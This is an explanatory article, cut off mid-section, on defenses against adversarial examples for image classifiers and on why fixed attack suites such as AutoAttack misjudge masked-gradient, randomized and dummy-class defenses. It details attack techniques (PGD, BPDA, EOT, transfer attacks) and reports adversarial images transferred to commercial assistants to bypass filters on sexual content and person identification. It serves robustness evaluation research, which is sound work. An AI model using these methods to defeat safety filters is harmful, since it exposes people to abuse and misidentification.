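# Randomized, test-time and detection defenses against adversarial examples, and why fixed attack ensembles misjudge them

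## What does a fixed attack ensemble measure, and when does it mislead?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that give a photograph one label from a fixed list. An attacker who chooses the pixel changes carefully can make a network give a quite different label to a photograph it had labelled correctly, although the two versions look the same to a person. Researchers have studied the effect since about 2013 and have proposed many defenses. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over thirty that passed peer review but that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

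It is now harder to doubt that anyone would bother to attack an image classifier this way, though the doubt was long reasonable. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) used a years-old method to alter images with only public CLIP models (networks that relate images to text), then showed them to commercial assistants, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. This is a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the change on one model and tries it on another. In hundreds of attempts to make the assistants misidentify people or let through sexual images, the attacks succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time, depending on the task and the model.

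To compare defenses, researchers need a number. Write $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $f(x)$ for the scores, one per class, that the classifier computes. These scores are its logits, and the class with the highest one is its answer. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ and succeeds if

$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

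Here $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the most the attacker may change each value. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. The usual budget on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, so the attacker may move every value by up to eight steps. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more classes, it is 4/255.

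Researchers also have to specify what the attacker knows. They usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network's architecture, its weights and every detail of the defense. If the defense uses random numbers, the attacker knows their distribution but not future draws. This assumption deliberately favors the attacker, because a defense that works only while it stays secret is not very useful.

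Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the main public leaderboard. In practice, people run an attack and count the images that are still classified correctly. Some of those images may have adversarial examples that the attack missed, so any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose one.

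An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a mathematical proof can give a lower bound. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked a handwritten-digit network trained so that such proofs would work. The network still classified 93.96% of the test images correctly after the attack, and the proof guarantees 93.32%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. Proofs usually guarantee much lower accuracy than attacks measure, and on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget researchers mostly have only the upper bound.

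### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to look for adversarial examples is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker chooses a loss $L$, a number that rises as the classifier does worse on the image. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The attacker starts at a random point within the budget and repeats

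$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i,y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. The attacker uses only the gradient's sign and moves every value by the same step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection then moves any value that exceeds the budget back to the nearest allowed value. For example, if a value started at 100 out of 255 and the budget is 8, the projection changes 109 to 108.

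PGD leaves several choices open (step size, number of steps, number of random starts, and the loss itself), and they strongly affect the result. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined a group of networks trained to disagree with one another. Their designers had run PGD for ten steps and reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01. Tripling the step size lowered the figure to 26%. Using 50 steps then lowered it to 20%, using 250 steps to 10%, and adding three random starts per image to 7%. None of these changes required any understanding of the defense. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original, reduced accuracy to 0% after a few repeats.

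*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still lists sensitivity to attack settings as a weakness of robustness figures based on PGD.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, with all settings fixed in advance so that nobody could tune it badly. They traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, and built a replacement for each.

Auto-PGD (APGD) is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with a step size of twice the budget to explore widely. At fixed checkpoints (after 22, 41 and 57 of 100 steps, and then more often), it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After each halving, it resumes from the best point it has found.

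PGD with the cross-entropy loss can fail when a network's logits are large. Suppose a network gives three classes the logits 12, 2 and 1, and the first class is correct. The network's probability for that class is about 0.99994, so the gradient is small, but this does no harm because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change how the network classifies any image, but it brings the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The computed gradient is then exactly 0, and PGD has no direction to move in. Training can accidentally produce logits large enough to cause this.

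Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{w - z_y}{m_1 - m_3} .$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $w$ is the highest logit of any wrong class. The largest and third-largest logits overall are $m_1$ and $m_3$. In the example, the loss is −10/11 before the multiplication and −1000/1100 after it, which is the same number.

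The standard version of AutoAttack runs these four attacks:

- APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- APGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, which tries to push the image into one chosen wrong class, and does so for nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, also aimed at nine classes in turn, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label instead of the most harmful change within the budget.
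- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It makes random changes, keeps those that help, and needs only the classifier's output scores, for up to 5,000 queries.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four. The ensemble can break more images than any single attack because different attacks break different images. On a well-known 2018 CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, robust accuracy is 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10% under the four attacks individually, and 44.04% under the ensemble.

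The case for using diverse attacks is stronger when one of them fails badly. For one CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests, APGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% robust accuracy, close to the model's 93.52% on unaltered images, while the targeted DLR attack left 0%. An evaluation using only the first attack would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. In the exception, the difference was 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had used PGD with 180 restarts. This is a strong result for a procedure that is not adapted to each defense, and it explains why AutoAttack displaced hand-tuned PGD. The RobustBench leaderboard adopted it, and *Neither Adversarial Training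 Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the leaderboard's standard tool. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a study of how models leak training data, also relies on it because of its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test and said they did not regard it as the ultimate attack. Their caution was justified, because three of its four attacks follow gradients, and some defenses leave the attacker with gradients that don't help find adversarial examples.

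### Masked gradients

Attackers usually use gradients to find adversarial examples. Gradient masking occurs when a defense makes those gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples within the perturbation budget. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) grouped the ways a defense's design can cause this into three types.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. A defense shatters gradients if it contains a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or if its arithmetic is numerically unstable.

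Defenses that classify with some randomness, for example by resizing the image by a random amount, produce stochastic gradients. The gradient from one random draw predicts the next one poorly, so the attacker has to average over many draws, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EOT).

Vanishing or exploding gradients appear when a defense runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output into the next run. To the attacker, this is one extremely deep network. If each pass halves the gradient, a hundred passes leave about $10^{-30}$ of it, and a gradient that doubles each time grows by a factor of about $10^{30}$, which is equally useless. Athalye and colleagues suggest a change of variables. If the defense maps every image onto a restricted set, the attacker can search within that set. The defense should leave those images unchanged, so the attacker need not differentiate through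 the loop.

They then examined the nine defenses at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They included a method for detecting adversarial examples, though its designers had not offered it as a defense. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The accuracy figures below are for each defense alone, after the new attacks.

| Defense | Form of masking | Data | Accuracy left |
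|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel value into a string of 0s and 1s) | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations (cropping, JPEG compression, patching from clean images) | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning (switches off random neurons) | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
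| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards more probable images) | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (replaces the image with one from a generative model) | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST digits | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues count six of the seven as completely circumvented and Defense-GAN as partially circumvented. "Completely" is slightly loose, since two of the six kept 5% and 9% accuracy, but the drops are large. The original papers had claimed 46% for PixelDefend and more than 60% for the strongest versions of the input transformations. Defense-GAN's 55% is less comforting than it looks, because it comes partly from the defense working imprecisely. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among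 the generative model's own images, which a perfect version of the defense would have passed through unchanged.

The two defenses that did not mask gradients both use adversarial training, in which the network learns to correctly label adversarial examples generated during training. Their claims held up. Some of the other defenses combined adversarial training with another idea. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack, but the new attack reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves by itself. The network had been trained against an attack that could not get around the encoding, so it learned to resist only that attack.

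### Attacking through a step that has no derivative

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) is the main tool for defeating defenses that rely on shattered gradients. A network computes scores from an image in a forward pass, and the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels in a backward pass. With BPDA, the attacker runs the real defense in the forward pass, but in the backward pass replaces the step that shatters the gradients with a smooth function that roughly approximates it. If that step cleans up the image and returns something close to the original, the simplest replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has derivative 1.

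A toy example with one pixel shows why this works. The pixel is $x = 0.52$ and the budget is 0.05, so the attacker can choose any value from 0.47 to 0.57. The defense rounds the pixel to the nearest tenth, $g(x)$. The classifier is right when the margin $0.58 - g(x)$ is positive, and the attacker's loss is the negative of that margin.

An ordinary PGD attacker differentiates the whole model, including the rounding step. Around 0.52 the rounded value is always 0.5, so a small change in $x$ has no effect and the gradient is 0. The attacker stays at 0.52 no matter how many steps he runs, and reports that the image is robust.

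The BPDA attacker rounds on the way forward and pretends on the way back that rounding has derivative 1. The loss rises with the rounded value at a rate of 1, so the estimated gradient is 1 and the sign is positive. With a step of 0.02:

| Step | Pixel | After rounding | Margin | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.08 | right |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.08 | right |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 | −0.02 | wrong |

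The first step seems to achieve nothing, and the attacker has to continue without any sign of progress. The second step crosses the rounding threshold, and the label changes well within the perturbation budget.

The real defense has to stay in the forward pass. If the attacker replaced rounding with the identity in both passes, he would be attacking a classifier without rounding. That classifier's margin at the edge of the budget is $0.58 - 0.57 = 0.01$, so he would conclude that no attack exists, even though in this toy the rounding has created an adversarial example that the plain classifier did not have. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the non-differentiable step in both passes was useless against one defense and many times less effective against another. They also found that BPDA usually needs more iterations than an ordinary attack, because each one is slightly inaccurate.

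Tramèr and colleagues warn that BPDA suits functions that are already almost differentiable, and that people are wrong to treat it as a way past any obstacle.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that suggest masked gradients. A one-step attack beats a many-step attack, or an attack without gradients beats one that uses them. Random sampling within the perturbation budget finds adversarial examples that PGD missed. Accuracy does not fall as the budget grows, or it stays above zero even when the attacker may change the image without limit.

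The last of these is the easiest to check, but people still misread it. One paper proposed a defense that combines several networks through an error-correcting code. It reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.5, and cited the decline in accuracy as the budget grew as evidence that the defense did not mask gradients. But at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than chance, which is 10% for ten classes. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the attack was failing and looked at the code. It passed the outputs through a chain of exponentials and logarithms that cancel mathematically but corrupt the computed gradient. Removing these operations and using a better loss cut accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to under 20%, and a few routine refinements to the attack cut it below 5%.

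Passing the checklist does not prove much, however. Athalye and colleagues said from the start that it might not cover every case, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that others had begun to treat it as a sufficient test. They argue that it cannot be conclusive for defenses that inject random noise into the network.

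### Thirteen defenses with their own adaptive attacks

After 2018 most researchers in the field accepted that a defense needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, one designed for that defense with knowledge of how it works. Tramèr and colleagues put the share of defenses evaluated this way at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defenses from the three leading machine-learning conferences, choosing them to illustrate different ideas, and circumvented all of them. They found no adaptive test in three of the original papers and an inadequate one in most of the others. Twelve of the thirteen author teams replied and confirmed the results.

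The new attacks were usually simpler than the designers' own. Some designers had copied an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense, without checking whether it suited theirs. Some had summed several loss terms that conflicted. Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known techniques, and they mainly advise finding the one or two parts of a defense that matter and attacking those with the simplest loss that captures the attack's goal.

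One of the thirteen, the k-winners-take-all network, is a good test of AutoAttack because several teams have measured it. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. The designers chose this function to make the gradient useless to attackers. A tiny change in the image alters which outputs are kept, so the loss consists of tiny plateaus separated by sudden jumps. They argued that gradient-free attacks would do no better, and tested mainly with transfer attacks. For the version with adversarial training, they reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

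Croce and Hein's AutoAttack measured the network's robust accuracy at 18.50%. Within the ensemble, FAB found no adversarial examples, the two APGD attacks left 39.99% and 32.34%, and the gradient-free Square Attack left 20.44%. When Croce and colleagues on the RobustBench team reran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the abrupt jumps in the loss by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at every step. This left the adversarially trained network with 0.16% robust accuracy, compared with the claim of 50.0% that they cite. Adversarial training alone gives a network of the same type over 40%, so the added defense removed nearly all of its robustness.

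AutoAttack showed without any human effort that the claim was badly wrong, but its estimate of 18.50% was still far too high. Because of this case, the RobustBench team added a warning that appears whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. They also decline to rank several kinds of defense on which they expect the standard attacks to fail. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in other defenses. The AutoAttack paper had evaluated four of the thirteen defenses they studied, and AutoAttack only weakened two of them, which tailored attacks broke completely. AutoAttack also cannot be run directly on defenses that reject suspicious images instead of labelling them.

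Tramèr and colleagues think this is unavoidable. They argue informally that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. This applies to a fixed ensemble, which is itself a given attack, and everyone knows what is in it. They concluded that no automated tool, however sophisticated, could evaluate defenses comprehensively.

This looks right for fixed programs, but it may not hold for an AI agent that reads the paper and writes a new attack. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving language-model agents the description and code of a defense and asking for adversarial images. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of 24 defenses that teachers had rewritten as clean exercises, but only 13% of 51 implementations taken from real research code. The best agent on the real implementations broke 21%. These results are for models from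 early 2025, so they give little evidence of what an agent could do now.

### Attacks with the wrong goal

A fixed ensemble can overestimate robustness even when gradients are not masked. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that has no random step or broken derivative, yet AutoAttack overestimates its robustness by a factor of two.

The defense adds a dummy class for each real one, such as "dummy cat" for "cat", so a classifier for $K$ classes has $2K$ outputs. During training, the designers steer ordinary pictures of cats towards "cat" and adversarially altered ones towards "dummy cat". When the classifier is in use, they read either output as "cat".

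AutoAttack's goal is to make some class other than the correct one score highest. For a picture of a cat, the easiest such class is "dummy cat", because the designers have trained the network to send altered cats there. The search therefore heads for the dummy class, and the final label is still "cat". To do real harm the attacker has to push both scores below that of some other class:

$$\max(z_y, z_{y+K}) < \max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} z_i .$$

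Yu and colleagues' attack uses a weighted sum of two losses, one against the true class and one against its dummy, with more weight on whichever class currently scores higher. Otherwise it follows the gradient with momentum in the ordinary way. On CIFAR-10, the strongest of the three dummy-class models they tested has 58.61% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 32.01% after 100 steps of the new attack, and 29.52% after a longer run with specific target classes. The new attack lowered this model's accuracy below AutoAttack's final result after three steps. The other two models fall from 57.18% to 31.32% and from 50.18% to 39.83%.

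## Which defenses do robustness leaderboards exclude, and why?

AutoAttack is unreliable on some kinds of defense, and the team that runs RobustBench responded by declining to rank those kinds. Croce and colleagues accept a classifier only if it meets three conditions:

- The gradients of its outputs with respect to the input are, in general, not zero.
- Its forward pass is fully deterministic, so the same image always gets the same scores.
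- Its forward pass contains no optimization loop. The classifier may not, for example, search for a cleaner version of each image before labelling it.

Croce and colleagues argue that defenses which break these rules often make the standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. No automatic test worked across such defenses, so ranking them would have meant writing a new attack for each submission. They chose to rank some defenses reliably rather than rank all of them and give some scores that were far too high.

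### What each rule keeps out

The rules follow the three forms of gradient masking fairly closely.

| Rule | Form of masking | Example of an excluded defense |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero gradients | Shattered | Thermometer encoding |
| Deterministic forward pass | Stochastic | ME-Net (deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image) |
| No optimization loop | Vanishing or exploding | Defense-GAN |

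An attacker whose gradient is zero can use an attack that needs only the classifier's outputs, which usually finds fewer adversarial examples, or BPDA, which requires someone to choose a smooth approximation of the step that shatters the gradients. The choice is obvious for rounding, but for other steps it takes thought and some trial and error, which a leaderboard with fixed attacks can't provide. Croce and colleagues say they knew of no defense that had reached competitive robustness through zero gradients alone, so this rule probably excluded few competitive defenses.

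The rule also admits some defenses that mask gradients. The k-winners-take-all network satisfies it and is on the leaderboard. Its gradients are nonzero, but they are a very poor guide to how the network behaves a short distance away.

Leaderboards require defenses to be deterministic partly for practical reasons. Averaging gradients over many random draws (expectation over transformation, or EOT) often works against randomized defenses, but Croce and colleagues point out that it is sometimes not enough. Randomness also interferes with attacks that use no gradients. Square Attack, for example, keeps a random change to the input if the classifier's scores then look better for the attack, but a randomized classifier's scores may improve by chance.

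Robust accuracy is also ambiguous for randomized defenses. If a network labels an altered image correctly in nine runs out of ten, the usual definition doesn't specify whether that image counts as robust. One evaluator might report the average over runs, and another might count the image only if the network is right every time. Their figures would not be comparable with each other or with those of a deterministic network.

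Optimization loops are a problem mainly because attacking them takes so much computation. To get a true gradient, the attacker has to differentiate through every pass of the loop, which Croce and colleagues describe as very difficult or extremely demanding computationally. In their timings, AutoAttack took 11.8 hours on one GPU for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network of moderate size. If a defense ran that network 20 times per image, the same evaluation would take about ten days, not counting the extra computation needed to differentiate through the loop. In practice, researchers attack such defenses with losses designed by hand for each one.

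### Do proofs earn an exemption?

In the RobustBench README, Croce and colleagues qualify their claim that defenses which break the rules often add little robustness. They make an exception, missing from the paper's list of rules, for defenses with concrete provable guarantees, such as the 2019 work of Cohen and colleagues, who derive guarantees from adding random noise to the input.

This exception applies only to the README's claim that rule-breaking defenses rarely help. The team does not offer to rank a randomized defense that comes with a proof. Elsewhere in the file, the team welcomes verifiably robust models and gives one from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard as an example. That model is a small five-layer network with a deterministic forward pass, so it needs no exemption. Its robust accuracy is 32.64% under AutoAttack, and the proof guarantees at least 32.24%, so the true figure is known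 to within half a point. However, provable robustness tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images. This model classifies only 44.73% of them correctly, while the leading models on the table manage over 93%.

### Where the rules came from

Two contests in 2018 had already run into the same difficulty. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) described a competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference in which submitted models faced submitted attacks on small photographs in 200 classes. An attack could send a model up to 1,000 images for each test photograph and received only the final label each time. The organizers wrote that simple methods such as gradient masking or built-in noise easily defeated most existing attacks.

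Their rules required a classifier to give the same decision for the same input every time. It also had to classify each image without any memory of earlier ones, because otherwise it could store the original photograph and recognize altered versions by comparison. Each model had 40 milliseconds per image, which left little time for an optimization loop, whether or not the organizers intended this.

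*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a second contest a month later, and Croce and colleagues trace some of their rules to it. The task was to tell birds from bicycles. In a warm-up phase, entrants had to withstand three fixed attacks. The first tried many rotations and shifts of the image. The second, SPSA, estimated gradients numerically by making small changes to the image and measuring how the model's output probabilities changed. The third, the Boundary Attack, used only the model's decisions and moved along the border between the two labels.

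Brown and colleagues expected people to beat these fixed attacks with uninteresting defenses, and they built one to show that this was possible. It adds random noise to the image, then replaces the classifier's scores with 1 for the top class and 0 for the other.

The replacement defeats SPSA by hiding small changes in the classifier's probabilities. If a small nudge lowers the probability for "bird" from 0.93 to 0.92, the attacker could use that difference to choose a direction, but the program outputs 1 both times. The noise defeats the Boundary Attack because it shifts the border slightly on every run, so the attacker can't follow it. Together, the two steps stopped both attacks completely.

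Rounding off the scores or adding noise would do little against a white-box attacker, who could take the scores before rounding and average over the noise. Brown and colleagues also noted that this gives no protection against rotations and shifts, because that attack tries them by brute force.

Brown and colleagues allowed such defenses. They planned to use the fixed attacks only as a warm-up, then pay people to break the entries, giving them the full code. The first defense to survive for 90 days would win a large prize. This is closer to how security researchers test other systems, and in principle it works for any kind of defense, but it takes much more organizing. By December 2019, one entry had scored 100% against every warm-up attack. In the last update to the repository for *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, the organizers were verifying that entry and preparing the full contest.

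### Benchmarks without restrictions

Other projects accepted any defense. The RobustML website collected designers' claims about their defenses, along with evaluations by outsiders. It ran no baseline attack, so every score depended on volunteers writing attacks. Croce and colleagues call it a valuable contribution but say that evaluations arrived too rarely to give a full picture of the field.

Automatic benchmarks without restrictions produced plenty of robustness figures, but not very reliable ones. Dong and colleagues ran common attacks on a few defenses and placed no limits on the type of model. According to Croce and colleagues, some of the resulting figures were higher than those in the defenses' own papers, which shouldn't happen in a serious attempt to break them. DEEPSEC, a benchmark by Ling and colleagues, tested many combinations of attacks and defenses but reported the average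 over attacks instead of the worst case. The CIFAR-10 model that kept 89.48% accuracy under one of AutoAttack's attacks and 0% under another would average about 45% across the two, even though it has no robustness.

RobustBench is a compromise between these approaches. Its team runs AutoAttack on each submission independently of the defense's designers and invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks. Entrants need a public paper and must share the trained model, though not necessarily with the public. The restrictions make the automatic evaluation workable.

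### Detectors

RobustBench also excludes detectors, which reject suspicious inputs instead of labelling them. None of the three rules mentions detectors, but the benchmark has no way to score them. Croce and colleagues define a classifier as a function that turns an image into one score per class, and an attack succeeds if the highest score belongs to a wrong class. A rejection is not a class, so scoring a detector would require another rule for how to count rejections.

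Robust accuracy depends heavily on how rejections are counted. Suppose an attacker alters 100 images, and the defense labels 30 correctly, mislabels 10 and rejects 60. Robust accuracy is 30% if rejections count as failures and 90% if they count as successes.

The 2018 contests scored abstention in opposite ways. In the contest run by Brendel and colleagues, the attacker won whenever a model failed to classify a legitimate input, so a detector gained nothing by rejecting inputs. Brown and colleagues let a model abstain on every adversarial input and penalized only confident mistakes. To stop models from abstaining on everything, they required each model to correctly label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images.

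Brown and colleagues' version seems fairer to detectors, and it is clearly the right one for some uses. For example, a home assistant does little harm by asking its owner to repeat a command. But this version produces two numbers, one for mistakes and one for wrongly rejected ordinary images, and there is no obvious way to fit both into a table with a single column for robust accuracy.

### Warnings and the "best known" column

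A model can satisfy all three rules and still fool AutoAttack, so RobustBench has further checks. AutoAttack itself prints a warning if a model appears to break one of the rules, but the warning is of limited use. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, describe the warning about randomness as easy to miss, and say that they had used AutoAttack on a randomized defense without realizing that it could fail. Users who follow the warning switch to a version of AutoAttack for randomized models. That version averages 20 gradient estimates at each step but drops Square Attack, so it has no gradient-free attack to use if the gradients are masked.

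The leaderboard also flags a score as potentially unreliable if Square Attack lowers it more than 0.2 points further than the gradient attacks do. The k-winners-take-all network prompted this flag and for a while was the only entry to carry it.

RobustBench also lists a "best known" robust accuracy, the lowest that anyone has obtained with any attack. A test question for language models on Nicholas Carlini's website, *Initial Query*, contains a copy of the full CIFAR-10 table with entries up to 2024. In that copy, the best known figure equals AutoAttack's for 81 of the 95 entries and is less than 0.4 points lower for another 12. The two entries with large differences are the two with the flag.

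This is good evidence for the flag, but slightly weaker than it looks. The two columns also agree when nobody has tried a stronger attack, which may be true of many entries. The flag is "unknown" for about a third of the entries, mostly older ones.

### A neural ODE on the leaderboard

The other flagged entry is SODEF, by Kang and colleagues (2021). It adds a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation numerically, to an existing robust network. The leaderboard includes SODEF even though the solver loops through many small steps, probably because the rule against loops concerns those that optimize something, and a solver only follows an equation from a starting point to an end point. The difference may not matter much to an attacker, who still has to differentiate through all the steps.

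Under AutoAttack, SODEF had 71.28% robust accuracy, higher than the 71.07% of the model at the top of the leaderboard. The evaluators then computed adversarial examples on the network that SODEF builds on and tested them on SODEF. This transfer attack reduced SODEF's score to 64.20%, which put it in twelfth place.

The original network's best known robust accuracy is 66.56%, so the added block seems to have made it slightly less robust, while raising accuracy on unaltered images from 92.23% to 93.73%. Without the transfer attack, a defense that appears to add no robustness would have led the table. The flag and the "best known" column worked as intended here, but the rule did not.

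### Masked gradients without breaking a rule

Boytsov and colleagues found a cleaner example. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary image classifier, kept the classifier's weights fixed, and trained only the denoiser on adversarial examples. They used a tiny learning rate and at most one pass over the training data, while normal adversarial training takes dozens of passes.

The combined model's design shows no sign of gradient masking. The model is deterministic, has no loop, and is differentiable throughout. Its front end also has a skip connection, a direct path from input to output that engineers normally add to help gradients flow.

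The gradients were nevertheless almost useless to attacks. On CIFAR-10, a standard ResNet-18 without adversarial training had 0% accuracy under 50-step PGD. With the front end it had 88%, barely below its 91% on unaltered images. AutoAttack's gradient attacks reduced accuracy to 75%. But Square Attack reduced it to 1%, and BPDA, which replaced the front end with the identity function in the backward pass, reduced it to 0%. Boytsov and colleagues looked for numerical errors that might explain this and found none. They can't fully explain why the training produces such strong masking, but it happened on all three datasets and with every type of network they tried.

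Their results were more troubling when the classifier behind the front end had some adversarial training, at a budget of 2/255. The transfer attack in the table below uses adversarial examples computed on the classifier without its front end. These still work because the front end barely changes the image. The attack budget is 8/255, and the sample is 500 CIFAR-10 images.

| Model | No attack | After gradient attacks | After Square Attack as well | Transfer attack |
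|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with front end | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Random choice among three such models | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

The single model meets all three of RobustBench's conditions. Square Attack's improvement of more than 50 points would far exceed the flag's threshold, so a careful reader would distrust the score. But the score, 41.0%, is nearly three times the true upper limit. When Boytsov and colleagues trained the classifier at the full budget of 8/255, it scored 60.8% under AutoAttack and 43.6% under the transfer attack, a smaller gap.

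The second row is the best argument for requiring determinism. The defense picks one of three models at random for each query. This adds almost no robustness but makes Square Attack nearly useless, so the defense scores 90.8% when its true robust accuracy is under 20%. No legitimate entry on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard comes close to 90.8%. Square Attack lowers the score by only 1.6 points beyond the gradient attacks, which is enough to raise the flag but doesn't show how wrong the score is.

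Boytsov and colleagues also found that randomness alone need not defeat AutoAttack. They built random ensembles from three different kinds of network, each with ordinary adversarial training and no front end. Plain PGD, which does no averaging, badly overestimated their robustness, leaving about 65% accuracy. AutoAttack left between 29% and 47%, depending on the training budget. This was slightly below the individual networks' average under PGD, which is about what one would expect from a sound evaluation. AutoAttack's serious failure requires both masked gradients and randomness, but RobustBench's rule excludes randomized models whether or not their gradients are masked.

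The flag can also miss failures unrelated to gradients. The dummy-class defenses that Yu and colleagues broke are deterministic and differentiable, but AutoAttack overestimates their robustness because it targets the wrong classes. Square Attack targets the same wrong classes, so there is no particular reason for it to beat the gradient attacks and trigger the flag.

### The cost of the rules, and whether any have gone

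Croce and colleagues concede that their restrictions could discourage research in some directions, but consider them unavoidable for a reliable benchmark. They said they were working to relax the restrictions as far as possible.

The cost seems real to me in one respect that they do not discuss.

The leaderboard doesn't evaluate defenses that break its rules, so readers have only the designer's own figures unless somebody volunteers to attack the defense. These are the defenses that most need an outside test. When Croce and colleagues wrote their paper, variants of adversarial training held the top places, partly because the rules had excluded many of the alternatives. Most of those alternatives did badly once someone attacked them properly, but the leaderboard doesn't show that.

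Croce and colleagues promised to lift some or all of the restrictions if a reliable standard evaluation for the excluded defenses became available, and named defenses that adapt at test time as a possible next step. They do not seem to have lifted any. RobustBench's website repository still listed all three rules in November 2025, and the page for its software package listed them in May 2026.

The maintainers do not revise these pages often, so the wording may not reflect their current views. The latest news item on the package page is from May 2022, although the page's list of models includes papers from 2024. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the main repository's last change as March 2025.

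## Does random behaviour at test time make a classifier more robust?

RobustBench does not rank randomized defenses because its attacks cannot score them reliably, but a defense that is hard to score may still work. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) argues that it is a mistake to expect randomness to disrupt attacks, and quotes two teams who believed it did so in their own designs. The belief is plausible because an attacker tunes a perturbation to one exact network, so much of that tuning should be wasted if the network behaves a little differently on every run.

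### Four ways to add randomness

Random resizing and padding scales an image to a random size and places it at a random position on a blank background, so the pixels land in slightly different places on each run. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, note that this defense came second in a 2017 competition, although its designers had not tested it against an attacker who knew about the resizing.

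At each layer, stochastic activation pruning keeps a random selection of the neurons' outputs, favoring the large ones, and sets the rest to zero.

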